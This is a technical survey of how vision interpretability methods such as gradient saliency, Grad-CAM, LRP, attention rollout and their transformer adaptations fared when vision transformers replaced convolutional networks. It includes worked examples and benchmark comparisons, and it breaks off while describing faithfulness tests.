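# What happened to vision interpretability tools when transformers replaced convolutional networks

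## How convolutional networks and transformers differ for someone trying to read them

Vision interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks that process images, including which parts of a picture drove the output, what the internal units respond to, and how those units work together. Researchers built most of its tools between about 2013 and 2021 for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant design in computer vision through the 2010s. They drew heatmaps over photographs, generated synthetic images that excite a chosen unit, labelled units with the names of objects and textures, and traced small circuits by hand from a network's weights. From late 2020, the transformer, a design that already dominated language processing, took over much of computer vision as well.

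Some of the tools run on a transformer unchanged, others need repair, and a few still produce a number that no longer means what it did on a CNN. Most of these differences come from a handful of properties that a CNN has by construction.

### Inside a convolutional network

A convolutional layer consists of small filters, often 3 by 3 positions. The layer slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The weights stay the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner responds to the same edge in the bottom right. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a map or channel, that records where the filter's pattern occurred and how strongly. A layer typically has dozens or hundreds of channels. After the sum, a function called the rectified linear unit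 (ReLU) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

The next layer does the same to the maps below it, so its filters combine edges into corners or curves. A unit's receptive field, the region of the image it depends on, covers only a few pixels in early layers and widens with depth. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured this in ResNets, the standard CNN family of the later 2010s, and found that receptive fields start out highly local and grow gradually. The maps shrink with depth, to 7 by 7 at the end of a ResNet-50. The network then averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to a linear classifier. InceptionV1, the 2014 classifier on which researchers did most of the early circuit work, ends the same way.

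### Inside a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer that language researchers were already using and changed as little as possible. They cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token, the way a language model treats a word. An image of height H and width W cut into patches of side P gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, that vector also happens to have 768 entries. The model adds a learned position vector to each token, because the tokens otherwise contain no information about where each patch was in the image.

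The network adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, in front of the patch tokens. It starts as a learned vector and collects information from the other tokens as it passes through the network, and its final state is the input to the classifier. This makes 197 vectors of width 768, and the shape stays the same through all 12 blocks.

Each block makes two additions to these vectors:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

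z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The running sum z is the residual stream. Every layer takes a normalized copy of z as its input and adds its output to z.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. ViT-Base has 12 attention heads per block, and each head computes a query vector and a key vector, both with 64 entries, for every token. The head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, and a softmax turns the results into weights A(i,j) that sum to one for each i. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors of all tokens, and adds a linear function of that average to token i. Each head therefore has 197 by 197 attention weights that change with every image, whereas a convolutional filter's weights stay fixed after training.

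The MLP layer works on each token alone. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU and projects the result back to 768. GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU that can output slightly negative values. Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of each token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned weights.

Very little of a ViT's architecture is specific to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a CNN has locality and two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

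### Which numbers are worth looking at one by one

Anyone reading a network has to decide which of its internal numbers to look at. In a CNN, the channels seem the obvious choice because each is a separate map that can be viewed directly. Whether it makes sense to look at coordinates one at a time in other networks depends on whether they have a privileged basis. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for cases where something in the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates.

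In a convolutional network, ReLU acts on each channel separately, so rotating the space of channels before the ReLU would change what the network computes. In a transformer, every layer reads the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation to each reading matrix, and get the same outputs for every input. This leaves no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be more meaningful than any other direction. Layer normalization complicates the argument slightly, but Elhage and colleagues show that everything in it except the division by the standard deviation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. ResNets also have a residual stream, but nonlinear functions act on it, so rotating it in the same way would change the outputs.

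| Activation | Size for one 224 × 224 image | Privileged basis |
|---|---|---|
| CNN channels after a ReLU | varies by layer | yes |
| ViT residual stream | 197 × 768 | no |
| Queries, keys and values of one head | 197 × 64 each | no |
| Attention pattern of one head | 197 × 197 | yes |
| MLP layer after its GELU | 197 × 3,072 | yes |

A transformer's architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special status, but training may. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, already allowed for exceptions caused by quirks of optimization. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, then repeated the pairing after rotating the coordinates at random.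 The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after rotation. The drop is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and matching against brain scans and linguistic features also got worse. The original coordinates still fell well short of the best rotation the team found, so the team calls them "partially canonical".

For image models, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports privileged axes in a transformer's MLP and attention branches but none in its residual stream. It uses this to reinterpret an earlier negative result on ViTs by Kapoor and colleagues, since a test on the coordinates of the stream or the class token would miss those axes. The MLP units are therefore a reasonable place to start for anyone who wants the nearest thing to a CNN channel. ViT-Base has 36,864 of them, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look at single units, but it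 doesn't guarantee that a unit will respond to only one thing, and Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting the MLP units of their language models.

### What the CNN tools took for granted

The older tools relied on four properties: maps that keep their place in the image, channels that mean something, local weights, and simple gradients.

A ViT keeps much of the spatial layout of a convolutional network. Its 196 patch tokens form a grid that never shrinks and is finer than the 7 by 7 grid at the end of a ResNet-50. Raghu and colleagues tested whether tokens in the last layer still describe their own patches by comparing them with patches of the input. In a ViT with a class token, interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, and the match was tighter than in a ResNet. When they trained a ViT to classify from the average of all tokens instead, much of this localization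 disappeared. ViTs also tend to store image-wide information in arbitrary patch tokens, which produces artifacts in their maps. Darcet and colleagues reduced this by adding four spare "register" tokens, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) recounts. The class token causes another problem for heatmap methods. In a ResNet, the class score is a sum over positions of the last map, but in a standard ViT, the final patch tokens do not feed the classifier.

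Vision transformers (ViTs) still have some meaningful channels in their MLP layers. Most software returns the residual stream as "the features" of a ViT, so people often apply tools there out of habit and miss these channels.

ViTs lack the local weights that convolutional networks have. In InceptionV1, one can lay out the weights connecting two curve detectors as a 5 by 5 grid and see that one curve excites the other along its tangent. Elhage and colleagues use this example to show that the same 25 numbers would be far harder to understand without their positions. In a ViT, position enters through attention patterns that change with every image. Convolution is a special case of attention, in which a 3 by 3 filter is equivalent to nine heads that each attend to one fixed offset and apply the filter's weights for that offset. Trained ViTs learn some similar heads. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer,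 Suri and colleagues compared ViTs from six training methods and found in every one some heads that attend a fixed step up, down or sideways from the current token. They think such heads are necessary because a ViT has no built-in way to detect that one feature sits directly to the left of another. But other heads in the same early layers attend across the whole image, and Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million pictures) don't learn to attend locally in those layers.

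A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is linear close to a given image, because each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, and the gradient gives the exact coefficients of that linear function. Batch normalization, the usual kind in CNNs, doesn't change this, because after training it amounts to a fixed linear step. A ViT has no such linear neighbourhood, which is easy to miss because software will still compute its gradients. GELU is curved, layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the token, and attention multiplies patterns by values when both depend on the image. The softmax adds another problem, which Elhage and colleagues describe for language models. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its gradient with respect to that token's key is close to zero, so a gradient-based score can miss whatever made the head attend to that token.

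### How complete the turnover was

The ViT preprint appeared in October 2020. Its largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for the best large ResNet and about 88.5% for the best CNN of any kind. It used roughly a quarter of the ResNet's training compute. Reaching that accuracy took 300 million training images. ViTs trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size.

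In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (January 2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and adopted one transformer design choice after another, but left out attention. The newer training recipe alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, so part of the apparent gap between the architectures came from training. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T, a comparable transformer. A version laid out like a plain ViT roughly matched ViTs at three sizes.

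A tool that fails on a ViT may also fail on a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt, in which case attention isn't the cause. In ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU and batch normalization with layer normalization, enlarged the filters to 7 by 7, and kept only one activation function per block. As a result, its gradients are no longer simple in the sense above, and no ReLU acts on its residual stream. Its spatial filters still treat each channel separately, though, which should leave the channels with some special status.

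Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the comparison to large amounts of compute. They trained a family of pure CNNs on about 4 billion labelled images, and their best model reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that published ViTs scoring between 90.2% and 90.45% would need 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same hardware. The comparison is imperfect because the ViTs had trained on a slightly different dataset and the team had tuned its CNNs for that particular chip. It is still good evidence that accuracy at equal compute did not decide between the two architectures. Smith and colleagues mention one practical advantage of ViTs, that the same components can handle several kinds of data.

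That advantage suits a major current use of image encoders described in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which is to supply patch tokens to a language model as extra input. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL among the open models that use ViTs this way. A typical ViT of this kind has roughly 400 million parameters, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), though *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) lists one with 5.5 billion. The main ViT in *DINOv3* (2025), which was trained on images alone, has nearly 7 billion.

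CNNs are still used in smaller roles. The DINOv3 team distilled its big ViT into a family of ConvNeXts as well as smaller ViTs. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes the ConvNeXts as models for use on devices, with 29 to 198 million parameters. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), a study of vision encoders for robot control, still tests RepViT, which is a 5-million-parameter mobile CNN despite its name. Neuroscientists also still use older CNNs. Six of the eight models in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) are CNNs, including AlexNet from 2012.

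The next step may be to remove the separate vision network, which would leave no image network to interpret on its own. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* uses a design from Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which raw image patches pass through little more than a linear layer before entering the language model.

### Two moves, and four verdicts

Computer vision moved from CNNs to transformers at about the same time as many of the researchers who had built the CNN tools moved from images to language models, and people often conflate the two changes. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared their work with the earlier project on InceptionV1 and concluded that its approach "needs to be significantly rethought in the context of language models". They were changing both the architecture and the kind of data. Some of the obstacles they met, above all attention heads, occur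 in any transformer, while others are specific to text. For example, adjusting an input gradually until a unit fires works naturally on pixels, which a ViT still has, but awkwardly on words, which can't be changed gradually. If a tool had no ViT version for some years, the problem may have been hard, or the people best placed to solve it may have been working on something else.

Each tool gets one of four verdicts. A tool *carried over unchanged* if the same procedure works on a ViT, apart from the choice of layer. It *carried over after repair* if someone had to replace a step that depended on convolution but kept the rest of the procedure. It *survived only as an idea* if researchers still want the same thing from a network but get it by a different method. It was *dropped* if they stopped trying to get it from transformers. For either of the first two verdicts, the tool's output must also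 be at least as faithful as it was on a CNN. Faithful output matches what the network computes, rather than just looking plausible. The verdicts apply only to transformers, since the old tools work as well on a ResNet-50 as they did before.

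## Showing which parts of an image drove a prediction

A network that labels a photograph "dog" may have relied on the dog, the leash or the grass behind it. Attribution methods are meant to show which. They estimate how much each pixel or patch contributed to one output, usually the score for one class, and display the estimates as a heatmap over the image.

### The procedures on a convolutional network

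Let F_c(x) be the score a network gives class c for image x. The simplest method, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published in 2013, takes the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel and drops the sign:

M(x) = |∂F_c(x) / ∂x|

A large gradient marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. This measures the pixel's sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as its contribution, so a common variant, input × gradient, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

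A gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of one image. Integrated gradients, from 2017, follows a straight line from a baseline image x′ (often all zeros) to x and adds up the gradients along the way:

M(x) = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x] dα

The scores add up to F_c(x) − F_c(x′) for any architecture. In practice, people approximate the integral with a few dozen steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

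Grad-CAM, also from 2017, works on the channels of a late layer. Let Aᵏ be the map of channel k, with Z positions. The method averages the gradient over each map to get a weight for that channel, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂F_c / ∂Aᵏ_ij

M = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

For a ResNet-50, this gives a blurry 7 by 7 map, but a good reason to trust it is that its entries before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant bias. This is because the classifier is linear in the averaged maps, so α_k is its weight for channel k divided by Z.

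Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the class score and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit i divides its relevance R_i among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The version for ReLU networks counts only positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_i [x_j⁺ w_ji⁺ / Σ_j′ x_j′⁺ w_j′i⁺] R_i

Here x_j is the output of unit j in the layer below, w_ji is the weight from j to i, and the plus sign sets negative numbers to zero. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

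Saliency and integrated gradients need only gradients, so they work on any differentiable network. Methods such as occlusion, which cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes, work on any model but are slow. Grad-CAM needs channels with a spatial layout, and LRP needs a rule written for each type of layer.

### What goes wrong on a transformer

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 images. It measured how much of each heatmap's total fell inside the object's outline. For plain saliency, the share was 44% on a ResNet-50 and 30% on a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), compared with 18% for a random map. A cruder test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. Integrated gradients passed on 92% of images with the ResNet and 64%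 with the ViT, compared with 61% for a random point.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) explains much of this decline with simple algebra. In a classical CNN, multiplying each input and each bias by its gradient and adding up the results gives exactly the network's output. This holds because, as described earlier, such a network is linear (plus a constant) close to a given image.

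In a transformer, multiplying each input by its gradient can give credits that add up to too much or too little. When attention multiplies a weight of 0.5 by a value of 4, the output is 2. The weight times its gradient is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the value times its gradient is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the total credit is 4, twice the output. Layer normalization has the opposite effect. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged, so the inputs times their gradients add up to almost exactly zero. A heatmap made from these gradients therefore gives too much credit to some routes through the network and almost none to others.

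Softmax saturation causes a further loss, because a head that attends almost entirely to one token has a near-zero gradient. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. If the tokens' values are 1 and 0, the head outputs about 1. The derivative of a softmax weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is about 0.000045 here. Multiplying this by the first token's score of 10 gives that score an attribution of about 0.0005. Yet lowering the score to 0 would reduce the token's weight to 0.5 and halve the head's output.

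The token still appears in the heatmap because its value has a gradient close to 1. But its high score may depend on information that an earlier layer brought in from another patch, and that patch loses credit. Integrated gradients recovers the missing half in this toy case because the path from 0 to 10 passes through scores where the softmax output still changes. It performs poorly on a real ViT, which suggests that saturation is only part of the problem.

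Grad-CAM fails on the final patch tokens of a standard ViT because they don't feed the classifier, so their gradient is exactly zero. People get around this in different ways and call all the results Grad-CAM. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) used the class token's attention weights in the last layer as the map and got poor results. Nishankar and colleagues used a common software recipe, which takes the patch tokens just before the last block's attention, where they still affect the class token. That version put 56% of its heatmap inside the object, compared with 58% on the ResNet.

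LRP runs into several problems in transformers. Its rule for ReLU networks doesn't fit GELU's negative values. Products of attention weights and values break the conservation of total relevance because they are counted twice, as they are with gradients. Chefer and colleagues show that skip connections preserve the total, but the relevance assigned to each input can become very large. For example, if the two inputs are 1,000 and −999, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999, and these values are passed to the next layer.

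Attention weights are a limited replacement for the old methods, although the network already computes them. They are the same whichever class one asks about, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gives a single map for both. They also leave out the values that the head moves and everything the MLP layers do.

### Multiplying attention through the layers

By the later layers each token already contains a mixture of many patches, so attention to a token isn't attention to the patch it started from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to undo this mixing. They average the attention matrix W of each layer over its heads, then average the result with the identity matrix I to account for the skip connection:

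A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

They then multiply these matrices from the last layer back to the first. The row for the class token gives one number per patch.

Take a toy ViT with a class token and two patches, one showing a dog and one a cat. In layer 1 every token puts attention of 0.2 on the class token, 0.2 on the dog and 0.6 on the cat. In layer 2 the class token puts 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on the dog and 0.2 on the cat. Averaging with the identity gives these rows:

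| Layer and receiving token | From class token | From dog | From cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, dog | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, cat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The dog's score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25. The cat's is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The remaining 0.40 belongs to the class token. In layer 2 alone, the dog gets three times as much attention as the cat, but rollout gives the cat the higher score because the class token and the dog's token had both taken in a good deal of information from the cat's token in layer 1.

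Abnar and Zuidema developed the method on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanked out one word at a time, and compared the effect with each word's score. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

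Rollout takes little compute and needs no backward pass. In the tests by Nishankar and colleagues, its maps changed less than any other method's when the image changed slightly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues from principle that rollout most directly shows how a transformer routes information. But the calculation doesn't depend on the class, so rollout can't show why a network chose "dog" over "cat". It also treats every attention weight as a positive contribution, even on patches that count against the answer.

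### Weighting attention by the gradient

In December 2020, about two months after the ViT preprint, Chefer and colleagues published a method whose results do depend on the class. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already used LRP to rank the heads of a transformer translation model, but did not carry it back to the input. Chefer and colleagues applied LRP through the whole network.

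The method starts with the score of the chosen class and propagates relevance backwards, counting only pairs of inputs and weights whose product isn't negative. At each skip connection or matrix product, it rescales the relevance of the two branches so that their total equals the relevance that arrived. This keeps the individual values from exploding and conserves their total.

They then have two numbers for every attention weight, its relevance R and its gradient ∇A. They multiply the two, set negative results to zero, average over the heads and add the identity:

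Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

The method multiplies the Ā matrices of all blocks, as in rollout, and takes the class token's row of the product as the heatmap. The gradient makes the heatmap specific to a class and gives more weight to the heads that mattered for that class.

The team tested the method on ViT-Base in two ways. They compared heatmaps with hand-drawn object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet pictures, measuring overlap as intersection over union. They also masked pixels gradually and recorded the area under the accuracy curve. If a heatmap is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first.

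| Method | Overlap with object (%), higher is better | Highest-scoring pixels removed first, lower is better | Lowest-scoring pixels removed first, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with its standard rule | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Attention in the last layer | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
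| LRP scores for the last layer's heads only | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Unrepaired LRP comes last on two of the three measures, so the rescaling was more than a minor improvement. The new method's lead over rollout is fairly modest, though, and only one point on the last measure. No single part of the method accounts for the whole gain. Removing the gradient cuts the overlap to 59.88, and using only the last block cuts it to 59.93.

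Their next paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), simplified the method by dropping LRP and multiplying the gradient by the attention weight itself. It also covered more kinds of transformer. In the toy ViT, suppose that more attention to the dog in layer 2 would raise the "dog" score and more attention to the cat would lower it, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives 0.6 and −0.2. The method discards negative products, so only the dog's patch keeps a score. For the class "cat", the gradients would have different signs, so the map would be different.

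On ViT-Base, the simpler version scored 17.32 and 54.61 in the two masking tests, practically the same as the original. It is probably the better choice for most users because it only records the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a custom version of every layer in the network.

Chefer and colleagues extended the 2020 method to transformers in which one set of tokens attends to another, such as the words of a question attending to an image. The extended method keeps a separate relevance matrix for each pairing (words to words, image to image, words to image and image to words). The matrices within one set start as the identity, and the cross matrices start at zero because no information has passed between the sets yet. Each layer then adds its contribution. They tested this on DETR, an object detector whose output tokens attend to an encoded image. Object masks made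 from the extended method's heatmaps reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the 2020 method and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable numbers, they had to lower the required overlap with the true mask from 0.5 to 0.2, which helped every method.

These maps are coarse because they have only one score per patch, and they discard all evidence against a class. They also stop at the attention weights and don't score the units in the MLP layers.

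### New rules for relevance propagation

The other kind of fix, like LRP, is meant to account for the entire network. A 2022 method by Ali and colleagues treats the attention pattern and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass, so relevance flows only through the values. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of this approach did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

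Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the operations that a transformer adds:

- Where attention weights multiply values, each side receives half of the relevance. This removes the double counting.
- Layer normalization passes relevance straight through. The rule matches what Ali and colleagues did, but now follows from a derivation.
- For the softmax, they linearize the function around its current input, so that some relevance continues to the queries and keys.

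If Z_j is the score of token j before the softmax and A_j its weight afterwards, the softmax rule works out as

R(Z_j) = Z_j × (R(A_j) − A_j × Σ_k R(A_k))

This rule doesn't fix saturation. In the earlier example, the dominant attention weight receives half of the head's relevance, or 0.5. With A_j at 0.99995, the terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so about 0.0002 reaches the token's score.

The new softmax rule seems to matter little on a ViT. Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and measured the area between the two curves. On a ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 6.19, Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method 2.60, integrated gradients 1.54 and rollout 1.31. But Ali and colleagues' method rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat's team added the γ-rule that AttnLRP also uses, an LRP rule that favours positive contributions and suppresses noise. Nearly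 all of the gain on images therefore came from a rule that already existed for CNNs.

Mehri and colleagues reached a similar design by modifying gradients. Their method, LibraGrad, leaves the network's forward pass unchanged. GELU can be written as its input times a gate between 0 and 1, and in the backward pass LibraGrad treats this gate, the attention pattern, and the divisor in layer normalization as constants. The remaining operations are linear, so the attributions again add up to the output, as they do on a CNN. Any gradient method can use the corrected gradients.

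The LibraGrad paper tested the method on a ViT-B by deleting the highest-ranked parts of ImageNet pictures first. Higher scores are better, and a random order scores 26.5. With LibraGrad, FullGrad+, which combines input × gradient from every layer with the bias terms, rose from 44.2 to 63.1, and a variant of Grad-CAM rose from 45.6 to 61.4. Plain input × gradient gained much less, from 34.4 to 38.6, so correct sums don't guarantee a good map. The method's drawback is that queries and keys never receive any credit. LibraGrad avoids the error that saturation caused in particular heads by ignoring the route through queries and keys in every head.

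In the same table, the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues scored 58.2 and AttnLRP 38.5, the reverse of the order that Achtibat and colleagues found. Different implementation choices may explain this, since the γ-rule alone more than doubled a score in their experiment. The disagreement is also a reason to be wary of any team's ranking of its own method, a problem that the tests in the next section address more closely.

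### How language models are handled

For a language model, the heatmap covers the words of the prompt and usually shows how much each contributed to the score of the next word. Most current language models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased toward the first tokens in a decoder, since every later token can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to decoders that also take images, and found large artifacts on the last two image patches instead. Its own method suppresses the attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes.

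Achtibat and colleagues tested several methods on LLaMA 2-7b as it predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. AttnLRP scored 10.93, the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues 9.79, and the method of Ali and colleagues 7.85. A random ordering scored −0.07, and rollout did worse at −3.49. The full set of rules helps noticeably more here than on images, although the simple gradient-weighted method comes close. AttnLRP also scores every internal unit in the same backward pass. The circuit researchers discussed later use gradients between internal features in a related way.

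*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), designed for language models, learns its scores by optimizing for small sets of tokens, internal representations or weights that are enough to preserve the output. The paper tests the method on a vision transformer with a single picture of a dog and a cat, which shows only that the method runs on such a model.

### The newest methods and the newest transformers

Recent work has extended the basic repairs, but no method is clearly best. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to the position information in each token. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) keeps the negative contributions that Chefer and colleagues discard, so its maps show evidence against a class as well as for it. In its own patch-removal test on ImageNet, the method scored 0.382, compared with 0.340 for an LRP baseline and 0.269 for rollout. On images with objects from two classes,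 rollout fell to 0.148 and the new method rose to 0.463, as expected if rollout's class-blind map marks both objects.

A more serious problem is that vision transformers no longer share one design. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. Neither has a class token, so rollout can't take its heatmap from that token's row of the attention matrix. Nishankar and colleagues reported no AttnLRP results for six of their seven transformers because AttnLRP's published software had no specific rules for those models' kinds of attention.

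Grad-CAM does well on most of these designs. Its highest point falls inside the object's box on every picture for Swin-B, but on only 55% for the larger EfficientViT, which is below chance. *HiLRP* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a final spatial map in EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT does have a 7 by 7 map, the same size as Swin's, but its activity is spread much more evenly over the image. Their explanation seems better because it is backed by a measurement. Across all eight networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on a ResNet is weak evidence that it will work on a given transformer.

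Two papers respond to this variety. *HiLRP* found that none of 14 earlier methods was reliable across all families, and it extends LRP to transformers that use windows and several resolutions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, so a new architecture needs new rules only if it contains a new elementary operation. It applies these rules by working backwards through the graph of operations that ordinary deep-learning software records.

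### Verdicts

These conclusions apply to plain ViTs such as ViT-Base. The comparison of faithfulness between CNNs and ViTs is provisional, because no study here measures both with a test that clearly separates good maps from bad ones.

| CNN method | On a ViT | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Runs, but gives much noisier maps; corrected gradients and weighted attention now do its job better | Survived only as an idea |
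| Integrated gradients | Runs, and its scores still sum correctly, but its peaks are barely better than chance at finding the object | Survived only as an idea |
| Grad-CAM | Works if the user takes patch tokens from before the last attention layer | Carried over after repair |
| LRP | Works with new rules for attention, normalization and skip connections | Carried over after repair |

The favourable verdict on Grad-CAM is less certain than the one on LRP. Grad-CAM's maps are about as well placed on a ViT as on a ResNet, but in tests by Nishankar and colleagues the ViT maps were about seven times as sensitive to small changes in the image. AttnLRP is still recognizably the 2015 LRP procedure, since it keeps the central idea of distributing the score backwards.

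This report gives no separate verdict on rollout or the methods of Chefer and colleagues, because they depend on attention matrices, which CNNs don't have. The gradient-weighted version is a reasonable default for someone who needs a class-specific map for a plain ViT and doesn't want to rewrite its layers. Rollout is better suited to describing where information travelled.

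## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

A heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph looks right, but so does an outline of the dog, which anyone can produce without a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some heatmaps from Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Since people can't judge by eye whether a heatmap is faithful, researchers change the network or the image and measure what happens.

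### Randomizing the network

The easiest test to run is to erase what the network has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. They also trained small networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images, so a faithful heatmap should look different for them than for a properly trained network.

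| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation (gradients that drop negative values at each ReLU) | Failed: the map barely changed when the weights did |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two maps) | Failed in the same way |
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | Mixed: the signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

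The result is mixed because both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still resembles the picture. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the values, so anyone who displays only absolute values would miss the change.

A method that fails this test is useless for debugging a network, because its maps don't depend on the network's weights. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method, since random noise that changed with the weights would pass too. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On that task, guided backpropagation passed the test, doing as well as the plain gradient.

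Adebayo and colleagues did not test any transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on HiT, and HiT's heatmaps changed a lot. Because HiT is a transformer designed to be interpretable, this result is only weak evidence about ordinary ViTs.

### Deleting the highest-scored pixels

The deletion test is Chefer and colleagues' masking test with the highest-scored pixels or patches removed first. A smaller area under the curve of class scores indicates a more faithful heatmap. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scored pixels first. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score should rise quickly.

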